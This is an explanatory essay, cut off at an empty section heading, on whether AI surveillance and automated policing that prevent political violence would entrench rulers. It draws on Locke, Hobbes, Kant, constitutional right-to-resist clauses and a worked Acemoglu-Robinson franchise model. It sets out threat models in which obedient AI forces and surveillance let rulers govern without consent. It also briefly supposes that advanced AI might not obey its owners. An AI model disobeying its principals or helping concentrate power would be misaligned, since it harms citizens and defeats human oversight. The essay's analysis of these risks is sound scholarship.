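# Would AI that reliably prevents political violence entrench incumbent regimes?

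## What the question asks

Political violence is the use of force to gain, keep or change political power. It includes an assassin shooting a minister and soldiers firing on a crowd to keep that minister in office. Governments have long tried to prevent violence against themselves by using guards and informers, opening letters and keeping police files. Many now also use artificial intelligence to recognise faces in camera footage, scan messages, and estimate who will cause trouble and where. If such tools worked well enough, they might also make rulers harder to remove.

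Most Americans reject political violence in general, but fewer rule it out as a way to hold the government accountable. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) surveyed 1,115 US adult citizens, starting two days after someone opened fire outside the White House Correspondents' Dinner. While 89% said it was inappropriate to threaten political opponents with violence, only 65% said that citizens are never justified in resorting to violence to hold their government or politicians accountable. Another 13% said they sometimes are, and most of the rest were unsure. In a separate poll, reported in Michigan Public's *Poll* (2025), three in ten Americans agreed that the country may need violence to get back on track, up 11 points in eighteen months.

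That reluctance to rule violence out is centuries old. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that a people may remove a government that betrays its purpose, and on one old view of politics, rulers behave better because they know this could happen. If that is right, a country that prevented every killing could lose a check on its rulers, even though preventing each one would be a clear gain.

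### The terms

A *regime* is the set of rules and the group of people that decide who rules a state and keep those rulers in power. When a British prime minister loses an election, the government changes but the regime stays. *Entrenchment* is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove rulers, or make them change course, against their will. A president might become entrenched by replacing police officers, who can refuse orders, with machines that cannot. A party that keeps winning fair elections is not entrenched in this sense, because voters could still remove it.

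A *coup* is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the head of government, as when Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. *Civil resistance* is organised unarmed opposition outside normal politics, such as strikes, boycotts and mass protest. In July 2026, for example, young Indians angry about leaked exam papers camped for days at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's usual protest ground, and forced the education minister to resign, according to The Pioneer's *Over 7,000 detained as protest splinters across Capital* (2026).

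Rulers can act against such opponents before they organise or gather, which is *preventive repression*, or after they have mobilised, which is *reactive repression*. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with episodes from Zimbabwe. In March 2011 the authorities learned of a planned opposition march, mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds and beat protesters. The United States expressed concern about the 2011 arrests but imposed new sanctions after the 2018 shootings. Andirin and colleagues found that, across countries, reactive repression predicted the onset of sanctions and preventive repression did not. So a ruler with the means to act early has a reason to do so, and anyone who judged prevention by the number of violent incidents would consider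 March 2011 in Zimbabwe a success.

### The argument for entrenchment

The argument has four steps:

1. A credible threat of revolt restrains rulers.
2. AI could remove that threat.
3. Nothing else would restrain rulers as well.
4. So rulers who hold such AI become harder to remove or to influence.

A threat of revolt is credible when rulers believe that a revolt would happen, and might succeed, if they conceded nothing. In YouGov's survey, 63% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that the police and the military would defeat a large number of citizens who took up arms. Rulers presumably make the same estimate with better information, and AI matters to the argument because it could change their estimate before anybody has rebelled.

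Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, states steps 2 and 4 directly. An automated police force needs fewer people, so a would-be autocrat has fewer people to win over. Machines feel no shame in front of a crowd and do not leak documents. Cheap cameras and drones let a government watch nearly everyone, which makes coups and mass protests harder to organise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument further into the future. Even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon them, but a dictator whose army and bureaucracy ran on obedient AI would not. Such a regime could store one perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its workforce with copies of it.

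Step 3 gets less attention than it should. Tokson, a law professor, wants courts to limit police use of AI cameras and civilian boards to oversee it. Those remedies make sense only if courts and boards can still restrain a government. Tokson answers that the limits have to be in place before an automated force has a monopoly of force in its area.

There are four views of the argument. People who believe that the threat of revolt restrains rulers accept every step and rely mainly on step 1. Others think that preventing political violence is mostly beneficial, and they dispute step 3 because elections, courts and unarmed movements can restrain rulers with fewer deaths.

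A third camp revises step 1. It argues that rulers have most to fear from defection, when their own soldiers, police and officials refuse to carry out orders. AI would then remove the restraint on rulers only if it replaced those people or guaranteed their obedience. Surveillance can even make rulers more dependent on them. Dragu and Przeworski, in *Preventive Repression*, model how the security agents who protect a ruler can use their position to gain political influence at the ruler's expense.

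People who doubt the technology dispute step 2. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that any system for predicting opposition must either flag many innocent people or miss real opponents, and that better engineering will not remove this tradeoff. Someone could accept this argument about prediction and still worry about loyal machines, so the views are compatible.

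The question also differs from step 2, because it is about preventing violence, while the argument depends on AI removing a threat. Police who stopped every bomber but left strikers alone would have prevented violence without affecting civil resistance, whereas police who kept people from meeting at all would have prevented peaceful resistance too. Rulers might also stop making concessions because they trusted a system that was bad at preventing either violence or resistance. Read literally, the question covers the state's own violence as well, so a system that reliably prevented political violence would have stopped the soldiers in Zimbabwe in 2018, but the police systems described below watch the public.

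### What "reliably prevents" could mean

In the weakest sense, preventing political violence means identifying the people involved afterwards. Police match footage of a riot against photographs they already hold and arrest the people they recognise. AI does this comparatively well, and even Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that it can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect. But this happens after the riot, and it helps only a regime that survives, because officers who carry out a successful coup need not worry about being recorded.

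Identification can still deter, because people who expect the police to recognise them may stay at home, whether or not the police could. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could observe any inmate at any moment, relied on the same effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the modern version a bluff. It makes people more obedient than the government's real capacity to watch them would, and it collapses when they see the system fail. While the bluff lasts, outsiders have little unrest to count. Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because their technology chills unrest before it starts (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024).

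A stronger claim is that police can predict who will act. Predictive policing means using data to estimate who will commit an offence or where one will occur, and acting on the estimate. In *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, Spitler (2026) reports that the technology company Palantir has sold its Gotham platform to police with assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations, and that other firms sell tools that pick out individuals as possible suspects. An error about a place wastes a patrol, but an error about a person can produce a false positive, meaning that the system flags a harmless individual as a threat. Finding an unknown plotter among millions is also much harder than recognising a face on file, a gap that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "a difference not of degree but of kind".

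Finally, police can physically stop people with barricades and closed metro stations, as they did around Jantar Mantar in October 2026, or increasingly with machines. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that follow a wanted person until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire a net. Closing a square is dependable because police don't have to predict what any particular person will do, but it also stops people who are peaceful.

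These methods probably work differently against different kinds of revolt. A mass protest needs large numbers, so a government may be able to stop one by frightening off a good part of the crowd. A few well-placed people can stage a coup, and they already run grave risks, so the government has to find them or be able to block them.

### How a police surveillance system works

A police surveillance system usually combines several older tools, starting with cameras on streets, in stations or on vans. Face-matching software turns each face into a string of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. It then compares that string with those on a watchlist of people the police want to find, and raises an alert when the similarity passes a set threshold. With a lower threshold, the police find more of the people they want but also stop more people by mistake. *From Democracies to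 Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that thirteen British police forces run live face matching from vans, and that their operators have wide discretion over its use.

Message monitoring works similarly, but it scans for words or images instead of faces. Chinese authorities have concentrated their surveillance of the Uyghurs, a Turkic people, in the Xinjiang region. Some residents there must install a phone app that alerts police to Arabic script or verses of the Quran, according to Tokson. Police can also learn a good deal without reading anything, because a month of a phone's location data shows where its owner sleeps and whom they meet.

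The system's power comes from linking databases. Once an identity number, a phone or a number plate appears in two databases, police can move from a face at a checkpoint to a home address and a list of contacts. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines biometric, medical, utility, location and communications records, and links to a database of second-hand cars. Sania and colleagues cite investigations which found that the platform's last stage used simple fixed rules, with no machine learning, to determine whom to detain. An officer then gets an alert and questions the person, detains them or lets them go.

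The same cameras and matching software can find a burglar or the organiser of a strike, depending on who is on the watchlist, and officials can change a watchlist in an afternoon. Moscow's metro introduced its face-recognition system, Sfera, as a way to pay fares, and police later used it against protesters. During the pandemic, China gave people colour-coded health passes on their phones. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' passes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Democracies have a milder form of the problem. American officers who search Flock Safety's number-plate records must log a purpose, but Sania and colleagues note that the entries are often too vague to audit.

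### Entrenching a party and entrenching a constitution

Suppose that colonels plot against an elected government, and the police discover the plot in the colonels' messages and arrest them. The governing party stays in office, but voters can still remove it at the next election, a power the colonels would have taken away. The surveillance has helped to entrench the constitution, the rules by which people choose and dismiss their rulers, but the party may be out within a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that better surveillance could have the benefit of exposing coup plots, though the same technology lets an authoritarian government find dissenters.

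But the same police could use the same software to read the opposition's campaign plans. *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2022) takes a model from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches. The model would allow some surveillance technologies, but only within a system of checks in which people positioned against the government hold real power. For a coup-detection system, that would mean at least that somebody outside the executive can inspect the watchlist. Another question is whether the ruling party would build the same system if it expected its rivals to run it after the next election.

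A head of government can also threaten the constitution. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into the National Assembly. Political scientists call this a self-coup, and it falls outside the sense of "coup" used here because the head of government gave the orders. Staff and legislators barricaded doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson argues that automated forces would have followed their orders. A system under the president's sole command might have caught colonels plotting a coup, but it would have supported the president's self-coup.

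In a one-party state the distinction disappears, because protecting the constitution means protecting the party. A country can also hold regular elections and still exclude most of its people, as South Africa did under apartheid. A surveillance system that protected that constitution from revolt would have preserved white voters' power to change their government and left the black majority with none.

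## The view that the threat of revolt restrains rulers

Black South Africans under apartheid could not vote the government out, so any restraint on it had to come from outside elections. Most people in history have lived under such governments. On one view, the threat of an uprising restrained those governments, and rulers conceded most when an uprising looked likely to succeed. If AI removed that threat, people without a vote would have little bargaining power left, and voters would be less able to protect their right to vote.

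John Locke set out the moral part of this view in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he asked when a people may remove its government. The economic part came much later, when Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), modeled why elites who alone could vote extended the vote to others.

### Locke on trust and forfeiture

Locke treats rulers as trustees. People accept government because they want laws and judges to protect their property, a word he often uses for their lives and liberties as well as their goods. They give a legislature power only for that purpose. A ruler who turns that power against the people loses the right to rule them, just as a trustee who spends the trust's money on himself loses the right to manage it.

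According to Locke, a legislature forfeits its power when it tries to seize people's property or make itself master of their lives. A king forfeits his when he puts his own will in place of the law, stops the legislature from meeting or debating freely, bribes its members, changes the election rules without the people's consent, or hands the country to a foreign power. He also forfeits it by abandoning his duties, because laws can't protect people if nobody enforces them. Power then returns to the people, who may set up a new legislature in whatever form they think safest.

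Most injustices fall well short of this. In Chapter 18, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise, Chapters 16-19*, Locke says a traveller may kill a highwayman who demands his purse at sword point, even if it holds less than a shilling. But he may not even hurt a man who refuses to return £100 he agreed to hold, because a court can restore the money but not a life. Force is lawful only where someone has blocked the appeal to law or left no time for it, so a government whose courts still give redress has little to fear from Locke's doctrine.

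Locke argues that the people decide whether a ruler has broken their trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may judge the deputy's work and dismiss him. If the ruler rejects their verdict, no judge on earth has authority over both sides. Each person must then decide whether it is time for what Locke calls an appeal to heaven, which in practice means war. One difficulty with this view is that any faction can claim to be the people.

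Locke expected critics to say that his doctrine would cause constant rebellion. He replied that people dislike change and will bear great mistakes and many bad laws without revolting. A few aggrieved men cannot bring down a settled state, because nobody follows them until the abuse has reached the majority or seems to threaten everyone. People finally rise up after "a long train of abuses" that all point in one direction.

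Locke's other reply concerns rulers, and it matters most for AI. He thought people in power were the most likely to start a war against the law, because they have force at hand and flatterers around them. He would call such rulers rebels, since he defined a rebel as someone who brings back force where law had replaced it. He therefore thought the way to prevent rebellion was to show rulers the danger of starting one, and he called a people's power to replace a government that betrays them "the best fence against rebellion". If he was right, a country will see less fighting if its people are willing to fight a government that betrays them.

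Locke predicted that the threat of revolt would restrain rulers, but he did not test this. He used English history to show that people are slow to revolt, but supported his claim about rulers only by reasoning about their temptations. He even left it to "impartial history" to determine whether rulers or their subjects had more often started the trouble.

Locke also insisted that people may act before a tyranny is complete, because nobody is safe from tyranny if they can escape it only once they are wholly under it. Telling people to wait until they have lost their legislature, he wrote, is telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty later. Tokson's advice to limit automated policing early follows the same reasoning.

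### Modern defenders and their critics

Hobbes and Kant denied that revolution could ever be justified, but the dominant view in Western political philosophy since Locke has been more permissive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution*. Defenders of revolution today mostly have in mind what the philosopher Allen Buchanan calls a resolute severe tyranny. Such a regime is wholly undemocratic, keeps violating the basic rights of large parts of its population, and resists every effort at reform.

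Philosophers disagree more about whether revolt is justified against regimes that do less harm. Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that revolutionary war kills people and that lives outweigh political rights, so nobody may start such a war against a regime that merely denies people the vote. Jonathan Parry adds that some people's interests count in favour of a war only if those people consent to it, and rebels seldom have that consent. Finlay answers that a regime that bans opposition backs the ban with a threat of force, so the regime is to blame for the escalation if people claim their rights and bloodshed follows. Mattias Iser argues that a state that violates rights on a large scale also refuses to treat its citizens as equals, and that this separate wrong adds to the case for replacing it.

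The encyclopedia also describes a reply that resembles Locke's fence. When international institutions are too weak to stop a government from mistreating its citizens, as they often are, the threat of revolution may be the best available way to enforce decent government. Anyone weighing the harms and benefits of a revolution should count this effect on how rulers behave along with the immediate harms. AI that made revolution impossible could therefore do harm even in countries where nobody was planning one.

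But the defenders allow revolutionary war only when nothing less harmful would work. According to the encyclopedia, protest, general strikes and civil disobedience may force the necessary changes even in a state that shuts many people out of politics. So if AI stopped armed revolt but left strikes alone, it would remove a remedy that the defenders wanted people to use very rarely. The loss would be much greater if it also stopped strikes.

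### The right in written constitutions

Some states have put a right to resist into law, which is odd, since such a clause may help overthrow the government that adopts it. Ginsburg, Lansberg-Rodriguez and Versteeg (2013), in *When to Overthrow your Government*, examined every national constitution written between 1781 and 2011. The share with some version of the right was 5% for more than a century before the clauses began to spread, about 10% in the 1980s, and about 20% among current constitutions. The University of Virginia, where Versteeg teaches, counted 37 countries. Murphy (2025), in *Domestic Provision in Constitutional Law*, discusses about forty contemporary provisions and asks whether they are "sham law".

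Right-to-resist clauses differ in whom they let people resist. Since 1968, Germany's constitution has given all Germans the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. This protects the constitution against usurpers but doesn't allow people to replace it. El Salvador's constitution recognises a right to insurrection, but only to remove the offending officials until others can take over in the normal way. Older clauses are closer to Locke and are based on a natural right above any constitution.

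Ginsburg and colleagues found two different motives for adopting a constitutional right to resist. New democracies use the right to bind future governments, and a country's yearly chance of adopting it rose by about 1.5 percentage points around a transition to democracy. Officers who have just seized power use it to justify their coup, and the chance was almost 0.9 points higher in each of the five years after a coup. The coup effect appears only in Latin America.

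A constitutional right of resistance that justified one seizure of power can later be used against the people who wrote it. Cuba's 1940 constitution, written while Fulgencio Batista controlled the country, recognised resistance in defence of individual rights, and in 1953 Fidel Castro cited it at his trial for attacking one of Batista's barracks. The court convicted him by two votes to one. Venezuela adopted its clause under Hugo Chávez in 1999, and three years later a general cited it as he abandoned Chávez during mass protests. In Honduras in 2009 both sides used the same article, which left open Locke's question of who judges whether resistance is justified. The ousted president said it obliged people to restore him, while allies of the new government said it had entitled them to remove him.

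It is much less certain that the clauses restrain anybody. Ginsburg and colleagues leave the question to future research and offer only individual cases, some of them discouraging. Portugal's 1933 constitution, which António de Oliveira Salazar wrote for his dictatorship, gave people the right to resist any order that infringed their individual guarantees, but the regime never respected the rights the document listed.

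### The right and the power to use it

AI policing could take away people's power to revolt, though it could not abolish their moral right to do so, and a government that used it would not need to amend its constitution. Locke distinguished the right from the power, holding that a few oppressed people have every right to defend themselves by force but are "sure to perish" if they try it alone.

Ginsburg and colleagues use a model from the political scientist Barry Weingast to explain how a written right to resist could help restrain a ruler. In the model, a ruler faces two citizens and is tempted to rob one of them. If only one citizen protests, the police arrest them and the robbery goes ahead, but if both protest, the ruler has to back down. Each will protest only if they expect the other to, so they need a shared idea of what counts as going too far, which a right to resist can supply.

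Something like this happened in Accra during Ghana's elections in 2000, when soldiers began destroying ballot boxes at a polling station. The head of the bar association went on the radio and read out the article on citizens' right to resist, and the station replayed the interview repeatedly. A couple of hours later, voters chased the soldiers away. Lawyers already knew about the article, but the broadcast let each listener know that thousands of others had just heard it too.

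A government that could identify the first few people to arrive and detain them before the rest came would make the article useless without repealing it. It would not need to watch the whole population perfectly, because in Weingast's model the ruler is safe as long as the two citizens never challenge him together.

### Why an elite would share the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson ask why small, rich electorates in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed the rich more heavily. In their model, the rich did so because they feared a revolt and the vote was the only offer the poor would believe.

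The model has a poor majority and a rich elite that starts with all the political power. Everyone owns some capital, which stands for land, machines and skills. The state taxes income at a single rate and shares the revenue equally among everyone, so any tax moves money from rich to poor. A unit of capital earns A in the market, where the state can tax it, or a smaller amount, B, at home, where the state cannot. If the tax took more than (A − B)/A of market income, everyone would earn more by using their capital at home and the state would collect nothing, so neither the rich nor the poor ever set a higher rate.

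A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital. The poor permanently share the surviving fraction, µ, among themselves, and the elite get nothing. In some periods µ is zero, so nobody would revolt. In others, which occur with probability q, µ is high enough to make a revolt worth considering. A low q means that the threat is rare, perhaps because the poor are badly organised.

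Every period follows the same order:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite either give the poor the vote, or keep it and set the tax rate themselves.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they do not, and they now have the vote, they set the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to work and receive their income.

When no revolt is possible, the elite set the tax at zero. When one is possible, they would like to buy the poor off with a transfer, and they may promise to keep paying afterwards. The poor have no reason to believe this promise, because the elite will be free to set the tax at zero again as soon as the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they are the majority and will set the tax in every later period.

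So before accepting transfers, the poor compare what a revolt would bring them with the most that transfers could. Let H be the average amount of capital per person, h the amount a poor person owns, λ the share of people who are poor, and β the value today of one unit of income next period. A revolt is worth

µAH / [λ(1 − β)]

to each poor person. The best stream of transfers is worth

[Bh + (A − B)H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h)] / (1 − β).

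Bh + (A − B)H is a poor person's income in a period of maximum taxation. The term subtracted from this is the transfers that person will not receive in future quiet periods, and it shrinks as q rises. The two sums are equal at a value of q that Acemoglu and Robinson call q*. Transfers are enough to prevent a revolt if q is above q*, but the elite have to give up their monopoly on the vote if it is below.

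### A worked example

Suppose 80% of people are poor and own 0.5 units of capital each, while the other 20% own 3 units each. Average capital H is then 1, and the poor majority owns 40% of the total. Let A = 1, B = 0.7 and β = 0.9, so the highest workable tax is 30%.

A poor person earns 0.5 in every period with no tax, worth 5.00 over the whole future, and 0.65 with the vote, worth 6.50. The elite's choice depends on where the value of a revolt to that person falls between 5.00 and 6.50, and on how often a revolt is possible.

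| Chance that a revolt is possible (q) | Capital that survives a revolt (µ) | Value of a revolt to a poor person | Value of the best transfers | What the elite do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 6.00 | 5.83 | Extend the vote |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.63 | 5.83 | Make temporary transfers |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 4.88 | 5.83 | Concede nothing |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 6.00 | 6.10 | Make temporary transfers |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 6.00 | 5.56 | Extend the vote |

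In the rows with q at 0.5, a revolt is possible in half of all periods. When 48% of the capital would survive a revolt, q*, the threshold q must reach for transfers to satisfy the poor, is about 0.63, so the elite extend the vote. When 45% would survive, q* drops to about 0.35 and transfers suffice. The elite then tax at about 23% in periods when a revolt is possible and at zero in the rest. When less than 40% would survive, they concede nothing, because the poor already own 40% of the capital and a revolt would make them poorer.

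With µ held at 0.48, the elite's response depends on how often the poor have a chance to revolt. If the chance comes in seven periods out of ten (q = 0.7), the elite can prevent revolt with transfers alone, taxing at about 27% in those periods. If it comes in only three out of ten (q = 0.3), they have to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson remark on the paradox that a weaker threat wins a bigger concession. A frequent threat makes the elite's promises believable, because they will soon have to pay again. When chances to revolt are rare, the poor will not accept one payment and wait for the next. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, with its strong socialist party, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

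### Rarer revolts and hopeless revolts

AI could weaken the threat of revolt in at least two ways, which have different effects in the model. Surveillance that kept people from organising would mainly lower q, because people would less often be in a position to revolt. Loyal armed machines would make any revolt more damaging or more likely to fail, which works like a lower µ.

Making revolts rarer can backfire on the elite. In the example with µ at 0.48 and q at 0.7, suppose a surveillance system halves the opportunities for revolt, lowering q to 0.35. The next time the poor have one, transfers will no longer satisfy them, so the elite will have to extend the vote and will end up worse off than without the system. But they don't have to extend it until a revolt is next possible, which takes 1/q periods on average. That is about three periods when q is 0.35 and a hundred when q is 0.01, and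 for most of those hundred periods the poor receive nothing. In this example the elite come out ahead once q falls below about 0.15, so they would benefit from a system that removed nine in ten opportunities, and if q reached zero they would never concede anything.

Making revolt less rewarding by lowering µ has a simpler effect. With q held at 0.5, it moves the elite from granting the vote to offering transfers and then to offering nothing, and it never helps the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson leave out the chance of defeat, but it has a similar effect. Suppose that a revolt at µ = 0.48 could fail, and that failed rebels lose everything they have. The revolt is then worth 6.00 times its chance of success. Once that chance drops below five in six, the revolt is worth less than the 5.00 that the poor have anyway, and the elite can stop conceding. If failed rebels instead went back to their old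 lives, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. So the punishment that an AI-equipped police force could inflict on failed rebels may matter as much as how often it defeats them.

It also matters whether people see the change coming. If everyone knows this is the last period in which a revolt will ever be possible, transfers are worth at most 5.15 to a poor person, because they will stop next period and never resume. With µ at 0.45, where transfers would otherwise have been enough to prevent a revolt, a revolt is worth 5.63, so the elite have to extend the vote at once. If the threat disappeared without warning, the same elite would not have to concede anything. On this reasoning, people without a vote have most to gain by pressing for one just before such AI arrives, and rulers have most reason at that point to play down what they are building.

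### What the model assumes

All these results depend on simplifications, several of which concern things AI might change. In the models, a revolt always succeeds and everyone knows how much would survive it, so nobody miscalculates. In the cases above, the elite concede just enough to prevent a revolt. Real rulers can misjudge the danger. A ruler who trusted a surveillance system too much might refuse a concession and face a revolt that the system had failed to predict.

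In the model, the poor also act as one person. Acemoglu and Robinson partly justify this by assuming that rebels can exclude anyone who did not take part, so nobody gains by staying at home and waiting for a share. They admit that people might still stay at home because they expect others to, but they set that problem aside. It is the problem in Weingast's model, and surveillance probably protects rulers mainly by making it worse. Their own model represents it only through a single number, q, which neither side can alter.

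In the model, the elite can tax themselves or share power, but they have no police or army they could pay to put down a revolt. The model therefore leaves out the obvious alternative to conceding, as well as the chance that those forces would refuse to shoot. The elite also don't need the poor for anything. Each person's income comes from their own capital, so a strike would cost the rich nothing. This isolates the threat of revolt from every other kind of pressure the poor can apply.

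Finally, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen but think it relatively difficult to exclude people who already have the vote and parties to represent them. If AI made exclusion easy, the elite could withdraw the vote in the next quiet period, so the vote would be worth no more to the poor than a transfer. Where transfers were not enough, the elite would have nothing left to offer that could prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that both sides respond only to the current situation, not to past behaviour. When they drop that assumption, temporary transfers succeed in somewhat more cases, but the general pattern is the same.

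### When consent becomes optional

Writers who apply this reasoning to AI mostly consider revolts that would have no chance of succeeding. They are answering the reassuring prediction that if AI puts most people out of work, unrest will force whoever controls it to share the gains, for instance by paying everyone an income. This assumes that enough angry people can still make a government change course, as they often could in the past. A crowd could overwhelm soldiers by vastly outnumbering them, and once some of the ruler's guards thought they might lose, they had a reason to change sides, which gave the rest a reason to follow.

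On this view, AI that could do nearly all human work would remove each part of the threat of revolt that restrains rulers. A strike would not hurt an employer whose machines do the work. If a crowd brought down an armed drone, others would replace it immediately, and none would defect. Most plots would fail before anyone acted. Until now, even dictators have had to keep enough of the population tolerably content, but such AI would for the first time let rulers govern without popular consent.

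The same writers doubt that elections would solve the problem. Suppose voters secure a generous income for everyone, and some years later a government suspends elections. Today many people would come out to defend democracy, because they could expect to do badly under whatever replaced it. If such resistance no longer worked, the payments would continue only as long as the rulers chose to make them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, rulers could withdraw the vote and the people could never again revolt.

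The argument assumes that advanced AI will obey its owners. If it does not, rulers are at risk too. The argument also usually assumes that the chance of a successful revolt falls to zero, but the worked example suggests that this isn't necessary. If the penalty for failure is heavy enough, people may give up on a revolt that would probably succeed, and rulers can stop making concessions long before their machines are unbeatable.

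Still, rulers who no longer needed popular consent might go on seeking it for other reasons. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the enfranchisement of British women mostly to changed attitudes, since the suffragettes planted bombs and cut telegraph wires but never seriously threatened a revolution. But they add that votes for women redistributed little money from the rich to the poor. Supporting a whole population without work would cost the owners of AI much more.

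## The view that preventing political violence is mostly a gain

People who hold this view argue that political violence kills people and can bring down an elected government as easily as a tyranny. Even when it fails, it gives rulers an excuse to crack down on everyone else. They think a country that lost the threat of revolt would lose its most dangerous check on rulers but keep better ones in elections, courts and unarmed movements. Hobbes and Kant went further and denied that people have a right of revolution.

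### Hobbes on who would judge

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* (1651) soon after a civil war had led to the execution of England's king. He imagined people without a government, who live in fear because each decides alone what is a threat and how to meet it. To escape, they agree with one another to obey a single person or assembly, the sovereign. Because the sovereign promises nothing in return, it cannot break the agreement in the way that Locke's trustee can betray a trust.

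Hobbes explains why in chapter 18. If the sovereign had promised to rule well and his subjects disagreed about whether he had broken the promise, nobody would have the authority to settle the matter, so it would return "to the sword again". Appointing a judge over the sovereign would not help, Hobbes argues in chapter 29, because a judge who could punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end. He also thought that people who judge for themselves can justify anything. For example, ancient writers allowed the killing of tyrants but not of kings, so a man who wanted to kill his king only had to call him a tyrant first.

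Hobbes argued that the sovereign may do whatever seems necessary "beforehand" to prevent discord, and may decide which doctrines people teach and which books they publish, because actions come from opinions. This is preventive repression in its broadest form, and anyone who accepted Hobbes's premises would have little reason to object to AI policing. Hobbes admitted that subjects might suffer under so much power, but he thought the worst any government was likely to do to its people in general was "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war.

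Chapter 21 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* leaves subjects a few liberties. They may refuse the sovereign's order to kill themselves, and they may resist men who come to kill them. Rebels who already face execution may band together to defend their lives, even though their revolt was unjust. Subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign has the power to protect them. If AI kept that power from ever failing, the duty to obey might never end.

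Locke thought this was a bad bargain. He wrote that people who accepted it would be avoiding polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. He argued that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. He also denied that removing a ruler returns people to a war of all against all, because they remain a community when their government dissolves. He and Hobbes disagreed partly about how often revolts lead to long wars and how badly unchecked rulers behave, which are factual questions, but neither had figures on them.

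Another of Hobbes's reasons not to fear the sovereign was that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because their own strength depends on their subjects' vigour. That was plausible for a king who needed taxpayers and soldiers, but it is much less plausible for a ruler whose machines do the work and the fighting. AI could therefore come closer than any other technology to delivering Hobbes's peace while removing a main reason for thinking that peace safe.

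### Kant on a right to overthrow the constitution

Immanuel Kant shared many of the French revolutionaries' aims. *Kant and the French Revolution* explains that he defended individual rights and a republican constitution but rejected a right of revolution. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he rejected it even where the head of state has broken the original contract and rules tyrannically.

Kant argued that a constitution sets up a highest authority whose decisions are final. A constitution that also entitled the people to use force against that authority would contradict itself, because the authority would no longer be the highest. The people would need a second head of state to protect them from the first, and then a third to decide which of the two was right. This resembles Hobbes's regress of judges, but Kant was less concerned with the misery of war. He thought that people can have secure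 rights against one another only under a common public authority, so rebels who destroy that authority wrong everyone, even if they later set up a better one.

Kant defended subjects' freedom to criticise the government in print, and Wit (1999) argues in *Kant and the Limits of Civil Obedience* that Kantian respect for the law commands people to speak out for reform. A government that read everyone's messages to find future rebels would discourage the criticism that Kant relied on. Kant also accepted that a regime could change lawfully if the ruler gave up power. He thought Louis XVI had done this by handing the problem of the state's debts to an assembly, which suggests that a shortage of money can force a ruler to give way even when he does not fear a revolt.

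A follower of Locke can reply that the right of revolution comes from a moral law older than any constitution, not from a clause in one, so there is no contradiction. On this view, a king who governs by his own will has already overthrown the constitution, and the people who resist him are defending what is left of it. Germany's constitutional right to resist follows this reasoning, but the clause doesn't say who decides whether someone is trying to abolish the constitution. The two sides in Honduras in 2009 had the kind of dispute that Kant thought no constitution could settle.

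### Violence against elected governments

The modern argument concerns what violence does where people already have other remedies, so it does not need an absolute sovereign. The officers who overthrew Allende in Chile removed a president whom voters could have replaced. An assassin who kills an elected leader overrules millions of voters. Hobbes himself blamed the civil wars of Marius and Sulla, and then of Pompey and Caesar, for ending popular government in Rome. Some coups have removed dictators and led to elections, but a police force that stopped only plots against elected governments would be doing what most voters want.

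Violence can also strengthen the rulers it threatens by giving them a pretext for emergency powers. In February 1933 a Dutch communist set fire to the Reichstag, the German parliament building. The next day Hitler's government obtained a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and police arrested thousands of communists. After Turkish officers failed to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016, his government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. If reliable prevention had stopped the arsonist and the officers without the public knowing, both governments would have needed another pretext.

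A government that uses political violence as a pretext for repression might well find another pretext if the violence were prevented. A plot that police claim to have foiled can serve as one, and the public has to rely on the government's account of how serious it was. A prediction system could produce a steady supply of such plots. Some governments also repress without a pretext. The political scientists Ritter and Conrad studied dissent in African provinces and American states and found that, where governments were already repressing preventively, dissent had no significant effect on how much they repressed in response. So removing pretexts probably benefits mainly people whose government would not repress them without one.

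### Riots and the vote in the 1960s

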